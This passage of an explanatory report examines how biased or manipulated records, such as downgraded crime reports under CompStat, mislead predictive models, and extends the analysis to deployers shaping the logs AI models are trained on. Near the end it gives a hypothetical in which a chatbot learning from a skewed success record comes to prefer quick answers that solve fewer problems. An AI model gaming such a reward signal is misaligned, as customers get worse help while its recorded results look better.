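Levitt (1998), in *The Relationship Between Crime Reporting and Police*, made a related point about studies that use police figures to judge a policy. He explained that errors in the crime figures bias the estimate of the policy's effect if they are related to the policy, whereas random errors only make the estimate less precise.

The recording-rate formula shows why. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

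log(recorded crime) = log(recording rate) + log(true crime)

A researcher who measures how recorded crime changes with a policy is measuring the sum of the policy's effects on crime and on recording. If the policy has no effect on recording, the estimate includes only its effect on crime.

Levitt studied the effect of hiring more police. Victims may report more crimes when there are more officers to report them to, so recorded crime could rise while actual crime fell. He estimated this change in reporting from victim surveys in 26 cities in the early 1970s, from a national survey covering 1973 to 1991, and from the ratio of other crimes to murder, which nearly always comes to police attention. On average, each additional officer was associated with reports of about five serious crimes that would otherwise have gone unreported.

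The estimate is uncertain. In the city surveys, 10% more officers per resident was associated with a 1.1% higher reporting rate for robbery, but robbery was the only one of seven crimes with a statistically significant result after Levitt controlled for other factors. He also studied ordinary reporting and recording rather than falsification.

With CompStat, the bias would probably run in the opposite direction. If pressure on commanders lowers the recording rate, recorded crime will fall by more than true crime, and an evaluator who trusts the record will give CompStat too much credit.

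Each feature in a forecasting model plays the same role as the policy in Levitt's argument. Random recording errors that are unrelated to any feature largely cancel out over many examples. But if the errors are related to a feature, such as the precinct, the model will treat a difference in recording as a difference in crime.

Giving a model more features can therefore make it worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) studies models that predict a stand-in for the true outcome, such as arrest instead of criminal behaviour. It shows that developers should leave out a feature if, given the other features, it is positively related to either the stand-in or the true outcome and negatively related to the other. The precinct is such a feature in the example above, because being in A goes with more true thefts but fewer recorded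 ones. Without it, a model would predict 73 thefts for both precincts, which would not show which had more thefts but would avoid ranking them in the wrong order.

### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested how unequal reporting rates affect a model that predicts crime hotspots. It used a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, which asked whether they had been victims of a crime in the first half of the year and whether they had reported it. Reporting rates in the city's 19 urban districts ranged from 13% to 33%. The table shows five of these districts, and its last column is the product of the two before it.

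| District | Victims per 1,000 residents | Share who reported | Reporting victims per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 180 | 13% | 23 |
| Antonio Nariño | 150 | 33% | 50 |
| Kennedy | 130 | 28% | 36 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 120 | 15% | 18 |
| Usme | 90 | 33% | 30 |

Usaquén had the highest share of victims of all 19 districts but ranked about 14th in reported crime per resident. Usme had half as many victims per resident and still produced more reports. The survey reached about 500 people per district on average, and fewer than 100 of those would have been victims, so the reporting rate for each district is rough. This matters little for the simulation, which takes the rates as given.

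Akpinar and her colleagues generated six years of artificial crimes to match the survey's victimisation rates. They then made a second data set by keeping each crime with a probability equal to its district's reporting rate. They trained one model on all the crimes and another on the reported ones, using 1,500 days of data for each. In both models, a crime temporarily raises the risk of others nearby. PredPol's software uses a similar method. On each of 189 further days, the models picked the 50 one-kilometre squares where they expected the most crime, which together cover about 5.7% of the city. The researchers ran the whole simulation 50 times.

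The model given all the crimes predicted about the right number of hotspots in every district. The model given only reported crimes predicted 20.4% of the true number in Usaquén and 126.1% in Kennedy. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe also needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before this model would select it. A much simpler model, based on a moving average of past crimes in each square, had similar errors.

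Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate to correct for underreporting brought the number of hotspots in most districts closer to the truth, but it did not reliably pick out the right squares. In Usaquén, dividing by 13% made every reported crime count as nearly eight, and chance partly determined which squares had the few crimes that victims reported. Correcting the squares would require a reporting rate for each one, which no survey could realistically provide.

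This experiment is good evidence that unequal recording can mislead a forecasting model even when the model suits the data, since the researchers generated the crimes with the same kind of model that they trained. The missing crimes were ones that victims never reported, so the experiment does not measure the effect of police altering records. Alteration would have the same effect on the model if it produced the same recording rates.

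### Errors that engineers can correct

When a model sorts reports into categories, the equivalent problem is label noise, meaning that some labels in the training data are wrong. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) showed how to correct for it if the error rate is the same for every example in a category.

Suppose officers record 30% of robberies as larcenies and, by mistake, 2% of larcenies as robberies. If a certain kind of report describes a robbery with a true probability of p, the probability that its label says "robbery" is

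0.70 × p + 0.02 × (1 − p) = 0.02 + 0.68 × p

Among reports with a 60% true probability of being robberies, only about 43% will be labelled as robberies. A model that chooses the more common label will call them all larcenies, even though most are robberies. A true probability of 50% always corresponds to a recorded probability of 36%, so the engineers can correct this by setting the model to predict robbery whenever the recorded probability is above 36%. They can get the same result by giving mistakes on recorded robberies more weight during training.

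Natarajan and colleagues proved that, with these corrections and enough data, a model can approach the accuracy it would reach with clean labels. On one artificial data set, their methods were more than 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted. They assumed in the proof that engineers know the error rates, but in the experiments they chose the rates by trying several values.

The paper's introduction mentions adversaries who corrupt labels on purpose, but its method covers only random errors. An officer who wants to lower the robbery count has reason to choose carefully which reports to alter. A shove is easier to leave out of a report than a gunshot wound, and a victim who will not come back to the station house is less likely to complain. The chance of a wrong label would then differ from one robbery to the next.

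### Errors that depend on the situation

If the error rate varies with the situation, the record alone generally cannot show how to correct it. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (Weng and Engelhard, 2026) explains this difficulty for medical records, in which some patients have a condition that no doctor has diagnosed. The data contain only the product of two chances: that a patient has the condition, and that a doctor records it if so. A recorded chance of 30% could mean that the true chance is 30% and doctors record every case, or that it is 60% and they record half. More data would make the 30% more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

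Weng and Engelhard tested this on 4,000 artificial patients. Half had the condition, and half of those had a recorded diagnosis. Two features determined who had the condition, and two others influenced how soon a doctor diagnosed it. Methods that assumed a constant recording rate did much worse than a model trained on which patients actually had the condition. One of the methods that estimated a varying rate came close to that model, but only when the researchers specified which features affected diagnosis. It failed completely when it used all four features both to predict the condition and to estimate the recording rate. When diagnosis no longer depended on any feature, almost all the methods did equally well.

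Most methods also did worse when the patients most likely to have the condition took the longest to be diagnosed. A police department would face a similar problem if its busiest precincts were under the most pressure to downgrade crimes.

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proved a limit on what any method can achieve if it learns only from the recorded labels. Errors do the most damage where they change which label is more common. Suppose 70% of reports of a certain kind describe robberies, and officers label only 60% of those robberies correctly. Only 42% of the reports will then be labelled "robbery". If such cases could make up 10% of all reports, no such method can guarantee fewer than 5 percentage points of additional errors, however many reports it has. A method could do better with additional assumptions about where the errors fall. *Binary Classification with Instance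 and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) found a similar lower limit on additional errors, which rises in proportion to the amount of noise.

Zhu and colleagues also showed that training as if the labels were correct comes close to the best possible guarantee, but even the best guarantee includes those errors.

Later methods avoid the limit by making assumptions. *MIND* (2026), for instance, assumes that each example belongs to one of several hidden error types, each with its own error rates. That assumption may be reasonable when another model produced the labels, but for crime reports somebody would have to check it against evidence from outside the record.

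Even knowing the exact error rates may not be enough. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) gave neural networks the true error rates for the labels in image-recognition tasks. Accuracy rose early in training, then fell until the correction gave no advantage over ordinary training. The networks had enough capacity to memorise the wrong labels. This result is consistent with the guarantee of Natarajan and colleagues, which requires a lot of data relative to the model's complexity, but it limits how far engineers can rely on that guarantee for large networks.

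The kind of error can matter as much as the amount. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) created 90 test settings by degrading images and rows of census-style data, for instance by blurring a picture or deleting a value, and having a group of models label the results. Two popular methods for learning from noisy labels failed in ways they did not when unreliable labellers made a similar number of errors. Deleting a value is a little like leaving a shove out of a police report, though nobody in this experiment chose the deletions to make a total look better.

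Information from outside the reporting system can help separate how often problems occur from how often people report them. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) studied 9.6 million complaints that New Yorkers made to the city about problems such as rats and damaged streets. More complaints from a neighbourhood may mean worse conditions or residents who complain more readily. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) had found that people reported comparable incidents at three times the rate in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. Balachandar and colleagues added about a million government inspection ratings, leaving out inspections prompted by complaints. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 5.3 times as high as with complaints alone. This is a large improvement, but the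 ratio does not show how accurate the final predictions were.

### Tests of accuracy and fairness

Label errors also affect tests of whether a model is accurate or fair. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) examined scores that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Developers check these scores against later arrests, but some people reoffend without being caught. The researchers asked how many of these hidden cases would be enough to overturn a test result. To keep the calculation simple, they assumed that all the hidden cases were among white defendants.

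The researchers first looked at COMPAS, a commercial score. It had appeared to pass one test of fairness because Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rates of rearrest. Just 20 hidden cases could reverse that result if they all fell at the score level where the two groups already differed most. When the researchers limited how many cases could fall at any one level, 30 were enough.

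In data from Pennsylvania, the researchers' own score failed the same test. It would have passed if 1,001 white offenders had reoffended without being arrested. They would have made up 6.9% of all white reoffenders, including those not arrested.

Measures of accuracy were just as sensitive to unrecorded reoffending. COMPAS had an AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants, meaning that a randomly chosen defendant who was rearrested had about a 69% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one who was not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. If 5% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76, and at 12% it could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84.

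These are extreme cases, since the researchers placed the hidden offenders wherever they would change the result most. They show only that a test result could be wrong. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) explains when one kind of fairness test can be trusted. If a model has equal error rates for two groups when judged by the recorded labels, its true error rates are also equal, provided that the labels are equally unreliable for both groups. If the labels are less reliable for one group, the model can pass the test even though its true error rates differ.

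### What deliberate alteration changes

These experiments dealt with unreported crimes, offenders whom the police did not arrest, undiagnosed patients, and errors that researchers introduced. None used records altered to improve a performance figure. The recording-rate formula applies whatever the cause, because a missing robbery has the same effect on the count whether an officer hid it or the victim never called. But deliberate alteration is more likely to produce unequal recording rates, since the pressure to downgrade differs between precincts and some crimes are easier to disguise.

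An officer can change the features as well as the label. If officers often describe a shove but record the crime as petit larceny, a model that classifies reports may learn that a theft with a shove is petit larceny. If they also leave out the shove, the model learns nothing false about how to classify a report, because a theft without force is a larceny. But a model that forecasts robberies still has too few robberies in its training data.

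*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's records with those of similar areas to find unusual reporting. It warns that unusual reporting does not necessarily mean crimes are missing. The comparison would miss a reporting practice that all the similar areas shared, which might happen if their commanders faced the same questions each week.

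Most of the experiments also treat the recording rate as fixed. Akpinar and colleagues list this as a limitation of their simulation, because sending patrols to predicted hotspots could change the number of crimes and victims' willingness to report them.

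## How does reporting change once decisions depend on the record?

The share of crimes that gets recorded can change once people act on the record. Patrols that follow a forecast discover crimes in the places they visit that nobody would otherwise have recorded, which can distort the record without anyone being dishonest. A commander whose superiors judge him by a crime count has a reason to influence it, and can lower it deliberately by downgrading crimes to less serious offences that it leaves out.

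### The patrol feedback loop

Police learn of some crimes from residents' reports and discover others on patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) show in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that this difference matters because residents can report a burglary regardless of where police patrol, but officers can discover a drug sale only in a place they visit.

Suppose a department trains a forecasting model on its past incidents, and the north of the city has slightly more of them than the south. The model predicts more crime in the north, so the department sends more patrols there. Those officers discover and record crimes, while similar crimes in the south go unseen. When the department retrains the model, the recorded gap between north and south has widened, and the model recommends even more patrols for the north.

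Ensign and colleagues represent this process with an urn containing red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls is both the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol. Ideally, each area's share of patrols would match its share of crime.

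Even if the two areas have the same crime rate, the urn can settle on an unequal split. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, because chance discoveries in the first few days affect where the officer goes afterwards. If it starts with 600 red balls and 400 black ones, it will stay close to 60% red, so an imbalance in the old records persists.

Unequal crime rates lead to a more extreme result. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. If red balls make up a share x of the urn, the expected share of red among newly added balls is

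0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

When the urn is 50% red, 47.6% of new balls are red, and when it is 30% red, 28% are. On average, the share of red among new balls is always lower than in the urn, so red's share of the urn tends to keep falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn model eventually sends every patrol to B, although B should get only 52.4% of them.

The loop can be very slow. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and the officer makes one visit a day, it will take roughly 370 years to become 60% black. The loop runs faster if officers discover more crimes, if the crime rates differ more, or if the model discards old records. All three applied in a simulation based on estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. The average patrol discovered 3.69 incidents a day in one area and 2.82 in another, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000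 simulated days, the urn converged on sending all patrols to the busier area, which should have received 56.7% of them.

### Why residents' reports weaken the loop

Those results assume that the department uses only discovered crimes. Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come from both areas, whichever one the officer visits. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight and both reflect the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols, compared with its 56.7% share of crime. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, B would get 53.6% of patrols, compared with its 52.4% share of crime.

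Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports do not remove the error entirely, though it is small in these examples. But in their simulation, PredPol's forecasting method seemed to remain prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents. Still, the loop should be strongest for offences such as drug possession, which, unlike most of the seven felonies that CompStat tracks, rarely have a victim who calls the police.

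The proposed correction is to discard some records of the crimes that officers discover. If area A gets 90% of patrols, area B gets 10%, and the two have equal crime, officers will make about 90 discoveries in A for every 10 in B. The department keeps each discovery in A with a probability of 10%, B's share of patrols, and each discovery in B with a probability of 90%, A's share. On average that leaves nine from each area. Residents' reports stay in the data.

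The correction changes a model's training data, so a department can use it without access to the software's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's method in 300 simulated one-year runs. The uncorrected forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle on the right ratio, while the corrected ones still fluctuated, but around the right ratio. The correction relies on discovered and reported crimes both tracking true crime, and the researchers warn that it might fail otherwise.

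### When officers hide crime

Downgrading violates that assumption. In the earlier example, precinct A records 70 of its 100 thefts and precinct B records 76 of its 80. A forecast based on victims' reports would give A 48% of patrols, although it has 56% of the thefts. If thefts discovered by officers counted as much as reported ones, and officers downgraded both at the same rates, A would get 47%. If only discovered thefts counted, A would eventually get no patrols. The correction would bring A back to 48%, because it adjusts for where officers went but not for the thefts they downgraded.

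When police assign patrols according to recorded crime, the crimes that patrols discover add to the record, and this feedback alone leads police to send too many officers to the busier area. If officers also downgrade offences, the area can end up with too few patrols, because downgrading lowers the recorded count and each patrol withdrawn as a result means fewer crimes are discovered.

Under CompStat, commanders can also benefit from high figures in some categories. Moskos describes commanders who could not show a fall in crime and needed other numbers, such as arrests, to prove they were doing something. A precinct under pressure might therefore record fewer robberies and more drug arrests in the same month. A model that forecasts robberies could then direct patrols away from the precinct, while one that forecasts all recorded incidents could direct them towards it.

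The patrol loop can also arise without software. *A Behavioural Theory of Discrimination in Policing* (Hübert and Little, 2023) describes a police chief who divides officers' time between two groups and judges each group's crime rate by how many crimes the officers catch. A chief who forgets that officers catch more crime where they spend more time will overestimate crime in the group they police more.

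In the main example, group A's crime rate is 20% higher than group B's, and the chief has no prejudice against either. With correct beliefs, the chief would spend 54.5% of officers' time on A. With a moderate version of the mistake, the share settles at 63.6%, and the chief believes that A's crime rate is 75% higher. If the groups have equal crime rates and the chief has no prejudice, they end up equally policed. The model applies to crimes that police go looking for and much less to emergency calls.

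### Gibilisco and Horz on misreporting

An officer who alters a report is responding to whoever will read it. *Juking the Stats* (Gibilisco and Horz, 2026, accepted by the Review of Economic Studies) uses game theory to study how this affects crime statistics. In its model, an offender may commit a crime, and an enforcer chooses how much effort to make and what to report.

The enforcer may misreport because the report is also used to judge the enforcer. In August 2023 Gibilisco, a political scientist at the California Institute of Technology, explained in posts about an earlier draft that the police agent wants to appear to have chosen the right enforcement behaviour. In CompStat, superiors cannot watch every patrol, so they may take a low robbery count as evidence that a commander has done the job well. A commander who has not can give the same impression by reporting fewer robberies.

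The model can produce both underreporting and overreporting. It can also have more than one equilibrium (a set of choices in which neither player would gain by changing only their own). So two police forces with the same rules and penalties could, in principle, settle into different reporting habits.

Gibilisco explained how heavier penalties for manipulation can increase misreporting. The penalties directly deter lying, but they also give the agent more reason to choose the right enforcement behaviour, which makes the agent's reports more credible. False reports then become more useful to the agent because readers are more likely to believe them.

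A heavier penalty for false counts can fail to deter them if it also makes superiors more likely to believe low counts. In a made-up example, a commander gains 10 points if superiors believe a false low count, and they believe low counts 30% of the time. The expected gain from lying is 3 points, so a penalty of 4 deters it. If the penalty rises to 5 and superiors therefore believe low counts 60% of the time, the expected gain rises to 6, which exceeds the penalty. If belief rose only to 40%, the expected gain would be 4, and the heavier penalty would still deter lying.

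The result shows that stricter checks can backfire, but it doesn't show that they commonly do. After England and Wales introduced a new national recording standard and outside audits, police there recorded a much larger share of the crimes that victims reported, so stricter checks can also improve a record. Nobody has shown which effect would have been larger in New York, where the police department disciplined few officers for misclassifying crimes before 2012.

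### Why a policy's measured effect can be wrong

Gibilisco and Horz also find that a policy's effect on reported crime will not equal its effect on true crime, and that the reported figures can overstate or understate the true effect. Suppose a jobs programme reduces thefts in a precinct from 100 to 90. If officers recorded 70% of thefts before the programme and 80% afterwards, recorded thefts rise from 70 to 72, and the programme appears to have failed. If they record only 60% afterwards, recorded thefts fall from 70 to 54, and an evaluator would see a 23% fall when the true fall was 10%.

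Levitt had warned of this bias where errors in the record are related to the policy under study. In the newer model, Gibilisco wrote, any variable with a true effect on crime also directly affects the chance of misreporting, because the agent considers the offender's behaviour when deciding what to report. Even if a policy were assigned at random, estimates of its effect based on these reports would therefore be misleading.

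The same difficulty can arise when victims report fewer crimes, even if police misreport nothing. Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst (2025) studied Secure Communities, an American programme that involved police in detecting unauthorised immigrants. It made Hispanic victims less likely to report crimes and increased offending against them, yet the number of reported crimes did not change. The researchers estimate that a 10% fall in reporting increases offending by 7.9%. If victims had been reporting 500 of 1,000 offences, such a fall would lead to 1,079 offences and about 486 reports, so recorded crime would decrease slightly even though actual crime had risen.

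This evidence that reported and true crime can diverge is stronger than a game-theoretic model because it comes from a real programme. However, it concerns victims' fear of deportation, so it cannot show how officers respond to performance targets.

### When more reported crime is good news

Ortner and Chassang (2017) show in *Making Corruption Harder* that a department cannot, in general, compare two policies by counting the reports each produces, but that it can compare them by using reports in a narrower way.

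One model has an agency, a potential offender and a monitor. The offender might be a factory owner who may dump waste, and the monitor an inspector who may catch him. The owner can bribe the inspector to destroy the evidence. The agency sometimes detects a false report and dismisses the inspector, who loses his wage, so inspectors with more to lose demand larger bribes.

Ortner and Chassang prove that when an agency replaces a uniform wage with varied wages at the same average cost, reports and crime can each rise or fall, in any combination. Suppose there are 100 offences under the uniform wage and inspectors report 50 of them. Varied wages could lead to 60 offences and 54 reports, so that crime falls while reports rise, or to 120 offences and 36 reports, so that crime rises while reports fall.

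The narrower method uses differences that already exist between inspectors. Suppose 10% of them earn a low wage, 80% a middle wage and 10% a high one, with the middle wage halfway between the others. Inspectors on the low wage report an offence in 2% of their cases, those on the middle wage in 3% and those on the high wage in 8%. The overall rate is 3.4%. If half the inspectors were on the low wage and half on the high one, the agency would spend the same amount on wages, and the overall rate would rise to 5% if each wage group kept its current reporting rate.

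Ortner and Chassang prove that the effect on crime of a small move towards the new pay scheme is

a positive constant × (current reporting rate − recalculated reporting rate)

The difference here, 3.4% − 5%, is negative, so crime falls. The agency can learn the direction of the change without knowing the constant, but it needs the constant to learn the size. The calculation holds offenders' behaviour fixed, so a higher reporting rate means inspectors would refuse more bribes. Crime then becomes less profitable, and some offenders give it up.

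Ortner and Chassang cite Indian research by Iyer and colleagues as an example of the same pattern. When more women entered local government, reports of crimes against women rose while, in Ortner and Chassang's summary, actual crime fell.

The theorem covers only small changes. It also assumes that the policy does not make crime more rewarding and that each inspector responds only to his or her own incentives. It fits CompStat poorly, because burglars do not pay officers to downgrade burglaries, and a commander who wants lower figures can change the behaviour of a whole station at once. A rise in recorded crime after a department tightens its checks may still be a good sign, but the theorem does not prove this when pressure from superiors causes the misreporting.

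People who know about misconduct may also fear retaliation. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that an organisation can use unverifiable messages from whistleblowers to evaluate a policy, as long as it accounts for how the policy affects what they are willing to say.

### Two theories from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have their own theories of how data change in response to a model. These theories differ on who changes the data.

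Strategic classification, which Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues formalised in a 2016 paper of that name, assumes that the people a model classifies change their own features. The organisation announces its rule, f, and a person whose features are x can change them to y at a cost c(x, y). The person chooses the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

The organisation still wants to predict the true answer for the original x. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose honest credit score is at least 600, and each applicant finds it worthwhile to inflate the score by up to 50 points. The lender can set the threshold at 650, which applicants with honest scores of 600 or more can reach and others won't find it worthwhile to reach. But the lender has to know what it costs applicants to inflate their scores, and the rule forces an honest applicant with a score of 620 to inflate it or lose the loan.

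In police work, this theory would fit a burglar who knew how Patternizr compared crimes and varied his methods to avoid a match. It fits an officer who downgrades crimes less well, because Patternizr classifies pairs of crimes, not officers or commanders.

*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (2020) also models the police. In one version, an adjudicator announces a rule for deciding guilt, the police then choose how intensively to inspect each group, and people decide whether to commit a crime. The rule can therefore change how much crime there is, as well as how it appears in the data. Like accounts of CompStat, the paper attributes the police's motives to officers' career concerns, but the police in its model do not choose what to write.

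Performative prediction is more general. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the term in a 2020 paper of the same name for cases where using a model changes the data it is later used on. The data come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model's parameters, θ. The theory limits only how much D(θ) can change when θ changes a little. It does not specify who changes the data or why.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the model affects the data weakly enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

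A model's forecasts can stop changing with retraining and still be wrong about how much crime occurs. Suppose a precinct has 100 thefts every month, and its commander wants to report 80. To avoid suspicion, the staff report a number halfway between 80 and the model's latest forecast. If the model forecasts 100 thefts, they record 90. The department retrains the model on that figure, so it forecasts 90 the next month and the staff record 85. Both numbers approach 80, where the forecast matches the record but the record omits a fifth of the thefts.

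The table compares what each theory assumes.

| Theory | Who changes the data | How they change it | What they respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensign and colleagues | The department | It sends patrols to some places and not others | The model's forecast |
| Gibilisco and Horz | The enforcer | By misreporting what happened | The wish to appear to have enforced the law properly |
| Ortner and Chassang | The monitor, in return for a bribe | By destroying evidence | The bribe, the wage and the risk of detection |
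| Strategic classification | The person whom the model classifies | By altering his or her own features | The announced rule |
| Performative prediction | Anyone | In any way, within a limit on its size | The model in use |

### Officers were answering their superiors

The alteration of New York's crime reports most resembles the situation Gibilisco and Horz describe. Eterno and colleagues identify management pressure and misuse of the performance system as key explanations, and neither depends on a predictive model.

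Officers were altering reports years before the New York Police Department began using Patternizr in December 2016, so those who wrote its training data could not have been responding to its results. Neither strategic classification nor performative prediction therefore explains the altered reports, which were already a fault in the data when Patternizr was trained.

The dates do not rule out an effect on reporting after 2016, but Patternizr gives commanders little reason to alter a report, because it lists similar crimes for an analyst and does not rate precincts. A commander who wants an arrest has a reason to prefer accurate narratives, since they make a useful match more likely. The department has probably not retrained the models, so any later changes in reporting would affect the file that analysts search but not what the models learned.

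Retraining could create a different kind of feedback loop. Analysts are more likely to examine pairs of crimes that Patternizr ranks highly, so the patterns they confirm will tend to be ones the software can already find. If the department retrained the models on those patterns, they could become better at finding familiar links while learning little about other links. As with patrols, this could happen even if every officer wrote honest reports.

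A model can create pressure to alter records only if its output affects someone who writes them or supervises the writers. That person must also have some idea of how changing the record would change the output, and must expect to gain more than they risk. The altered records can distort the model's output only if they become part of its input or its later training data.

A crime forecast could give commanders a reason to record less crime if headquarters used it as a target. Commanders already have to explain why crime is higher than last year. If they had to explain why it was higher than the model predicted, they would benefit from keeping the count below the forecast, and a lower count would also reduce the next forecast. But if the department used the same forecast to allocate officers, a commander who wanted more of them would have a reason to record more crime.

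To show that the forecast changed reporting, researchers would have to separate its effect from that of existing CompStat pressure. A department could introduce the forecast in randomly chosen precincts and compare burglary calls with burglary reports before and after. If the share of calls without a report rose only in those precincts, the forecast would be the likely cause.

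## Can deployers shape the logs that AI models are trained on?

The New York police both wrote the crime reports and trained Patternizr on them. But today a developer such as OpenAI often trains the AI model, while a separate deployer, such as a shop that runs a customer-service chatbot on it, holds many of the logs of its use. The deployer can change what those logs contain and which of them the developer sees. It is much less clear that any deployer has done so to make its results look better.

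### The records that developers learn from

The most basic record is the conversation log, in which software saves what the user typed and what the model answered. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* gave people with personal accounts until October 2025 to choose whether the company could train its Claude models on their new chats and coding sessions. If a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic does not use it for future training.

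Users often react to an answer in their next message, for instance by correcting it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, extracted such reactions from two collections of conversations and found that training a model on their content improved its performance on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. A rating, such as a thumbs-up, is easier to use because the user states an opinion directly.

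Programmers leave a record when they accept or reject code that a model suggests. According to *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub began training on data from personal accounts for Copilot, its coding assistant, on 24 April 2026, unless the user opts out. GitHub says the data include the suggestions that programmers accept or modify.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses similar data to train a model called Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training favours those that earn a higher score, or reward. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the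 expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated, but it had the intended effect. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. On the same traffic, the number of accepted suggestions would hardly have changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that programmers did not want.

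Developers also learn from agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by running commands and editing files. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the use of its agent, Composer, turns users' responses into rewards, and releases a retrained version as often as every five hours.

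| Record | Writer | Judged party | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation log | The user and the model | The model, and sometimes the staff who run it | The developer |
| Rating | The user | The model's answer | The developer |
| Accepted or rejected code | The programmer | The model's suggestion, and sometimes the programmer's use of AI | The developer |
| Agent's work | The agent, its tools and the user who responds | The agent | The developer |

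Some companies record people's work directly. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reports that Meta is installing software on its US employees' computers to train agents on how they work. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* reports that startups that are closing down have also sold their staff's emails and chat messages for AI training. The staff were probably not writing for a model, but a seller can choose which messages to include.

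### What deployers can withhold

Developers see most business logs only if the business agrees. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company does not train on business customers' data by default, and Anthropic and GitHub have similar rules. The logs that developers receive therefore come from organisations that chose to share them, and these organisations may differ from the rest.

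OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* explains that an organisation can share data from all its projects or only from selected ones. In return, some organisations can use OpenAI's models for free, up to a daily limit. This rewards them for sharing a lot of data, but not for sharing data that look good. Organisations can also share the evaluations they use to test a model's answers, which show OpenAI what they count as a good answer.

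Anthropic has a programme for organisations willing to share sessions from its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program*, the sharing setting covers every member of the organisation, so it gives deployers less choice over what to share than OpenAI's does.

A shop's chatbot might handle 1,000 conversations a month and solve the customer's problem in 700 of them. The shop could share only its delivery enquiries with the model's developer and withhold the refund disputes, which the chatbot handles badly. Every log it shared would be accurate, but the developer would learn little about refunds. If the shop instead shared everything except half of the 300 failures, the chatbot's success rate would appear to be 82% (700 of 850) rather than 70%.

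The shop could also change what counts as success without altering the logs. Many customers give up without complaining. If the shop counts a problem as solved whenever the customer does not write again within a day, and 200 of the 300 unhappy customers stay silent, the success rate becomes 90%. Staff also raise the rate when they close tickets as solved too early. The chatbot could ask for a rating only when a conversation seems to have gone well, which would produce genuine ratings from an unrepresentative group of customers.

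A higher recorded success rate misleads a model only if the record overstates the success of some kinds of answer more than others, as with thefts in different precincts. Suppose careful answers solve 80% of problems and quick ones solve 60%. Of every 100 customers who get a careful answer, 20 still have a problem, and 5 of them give up. Of every 100 who get a quick answer, 40 still have a problem, and 30 of them give up. If the shop counts silence as success, careful answers score 85% and quick answers 90%, so a model that learns from the record will prefer quick answers, even though they solve fewer problems.

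There seems to be no public case of a deployer shaping the logs to make an AI system look better. Such a case would be hard to spot from outside because the logs are private. The danger is inferred from what the settings allow and from how people behave when they are judged by a count.

### Employees who pad their use of AI

The nearest documented behaviour is that of technology company employees who have inflated records of how much they use AI. Gergely interviewed some of them for *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. Microsoft tracks how many tokens its staff use, and one engineer there, afraid of seeming to use too few, asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered and had it build prototypes to throw away. Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum expected spend of $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, and some met it by asking these tools for software unrelated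 to their work.

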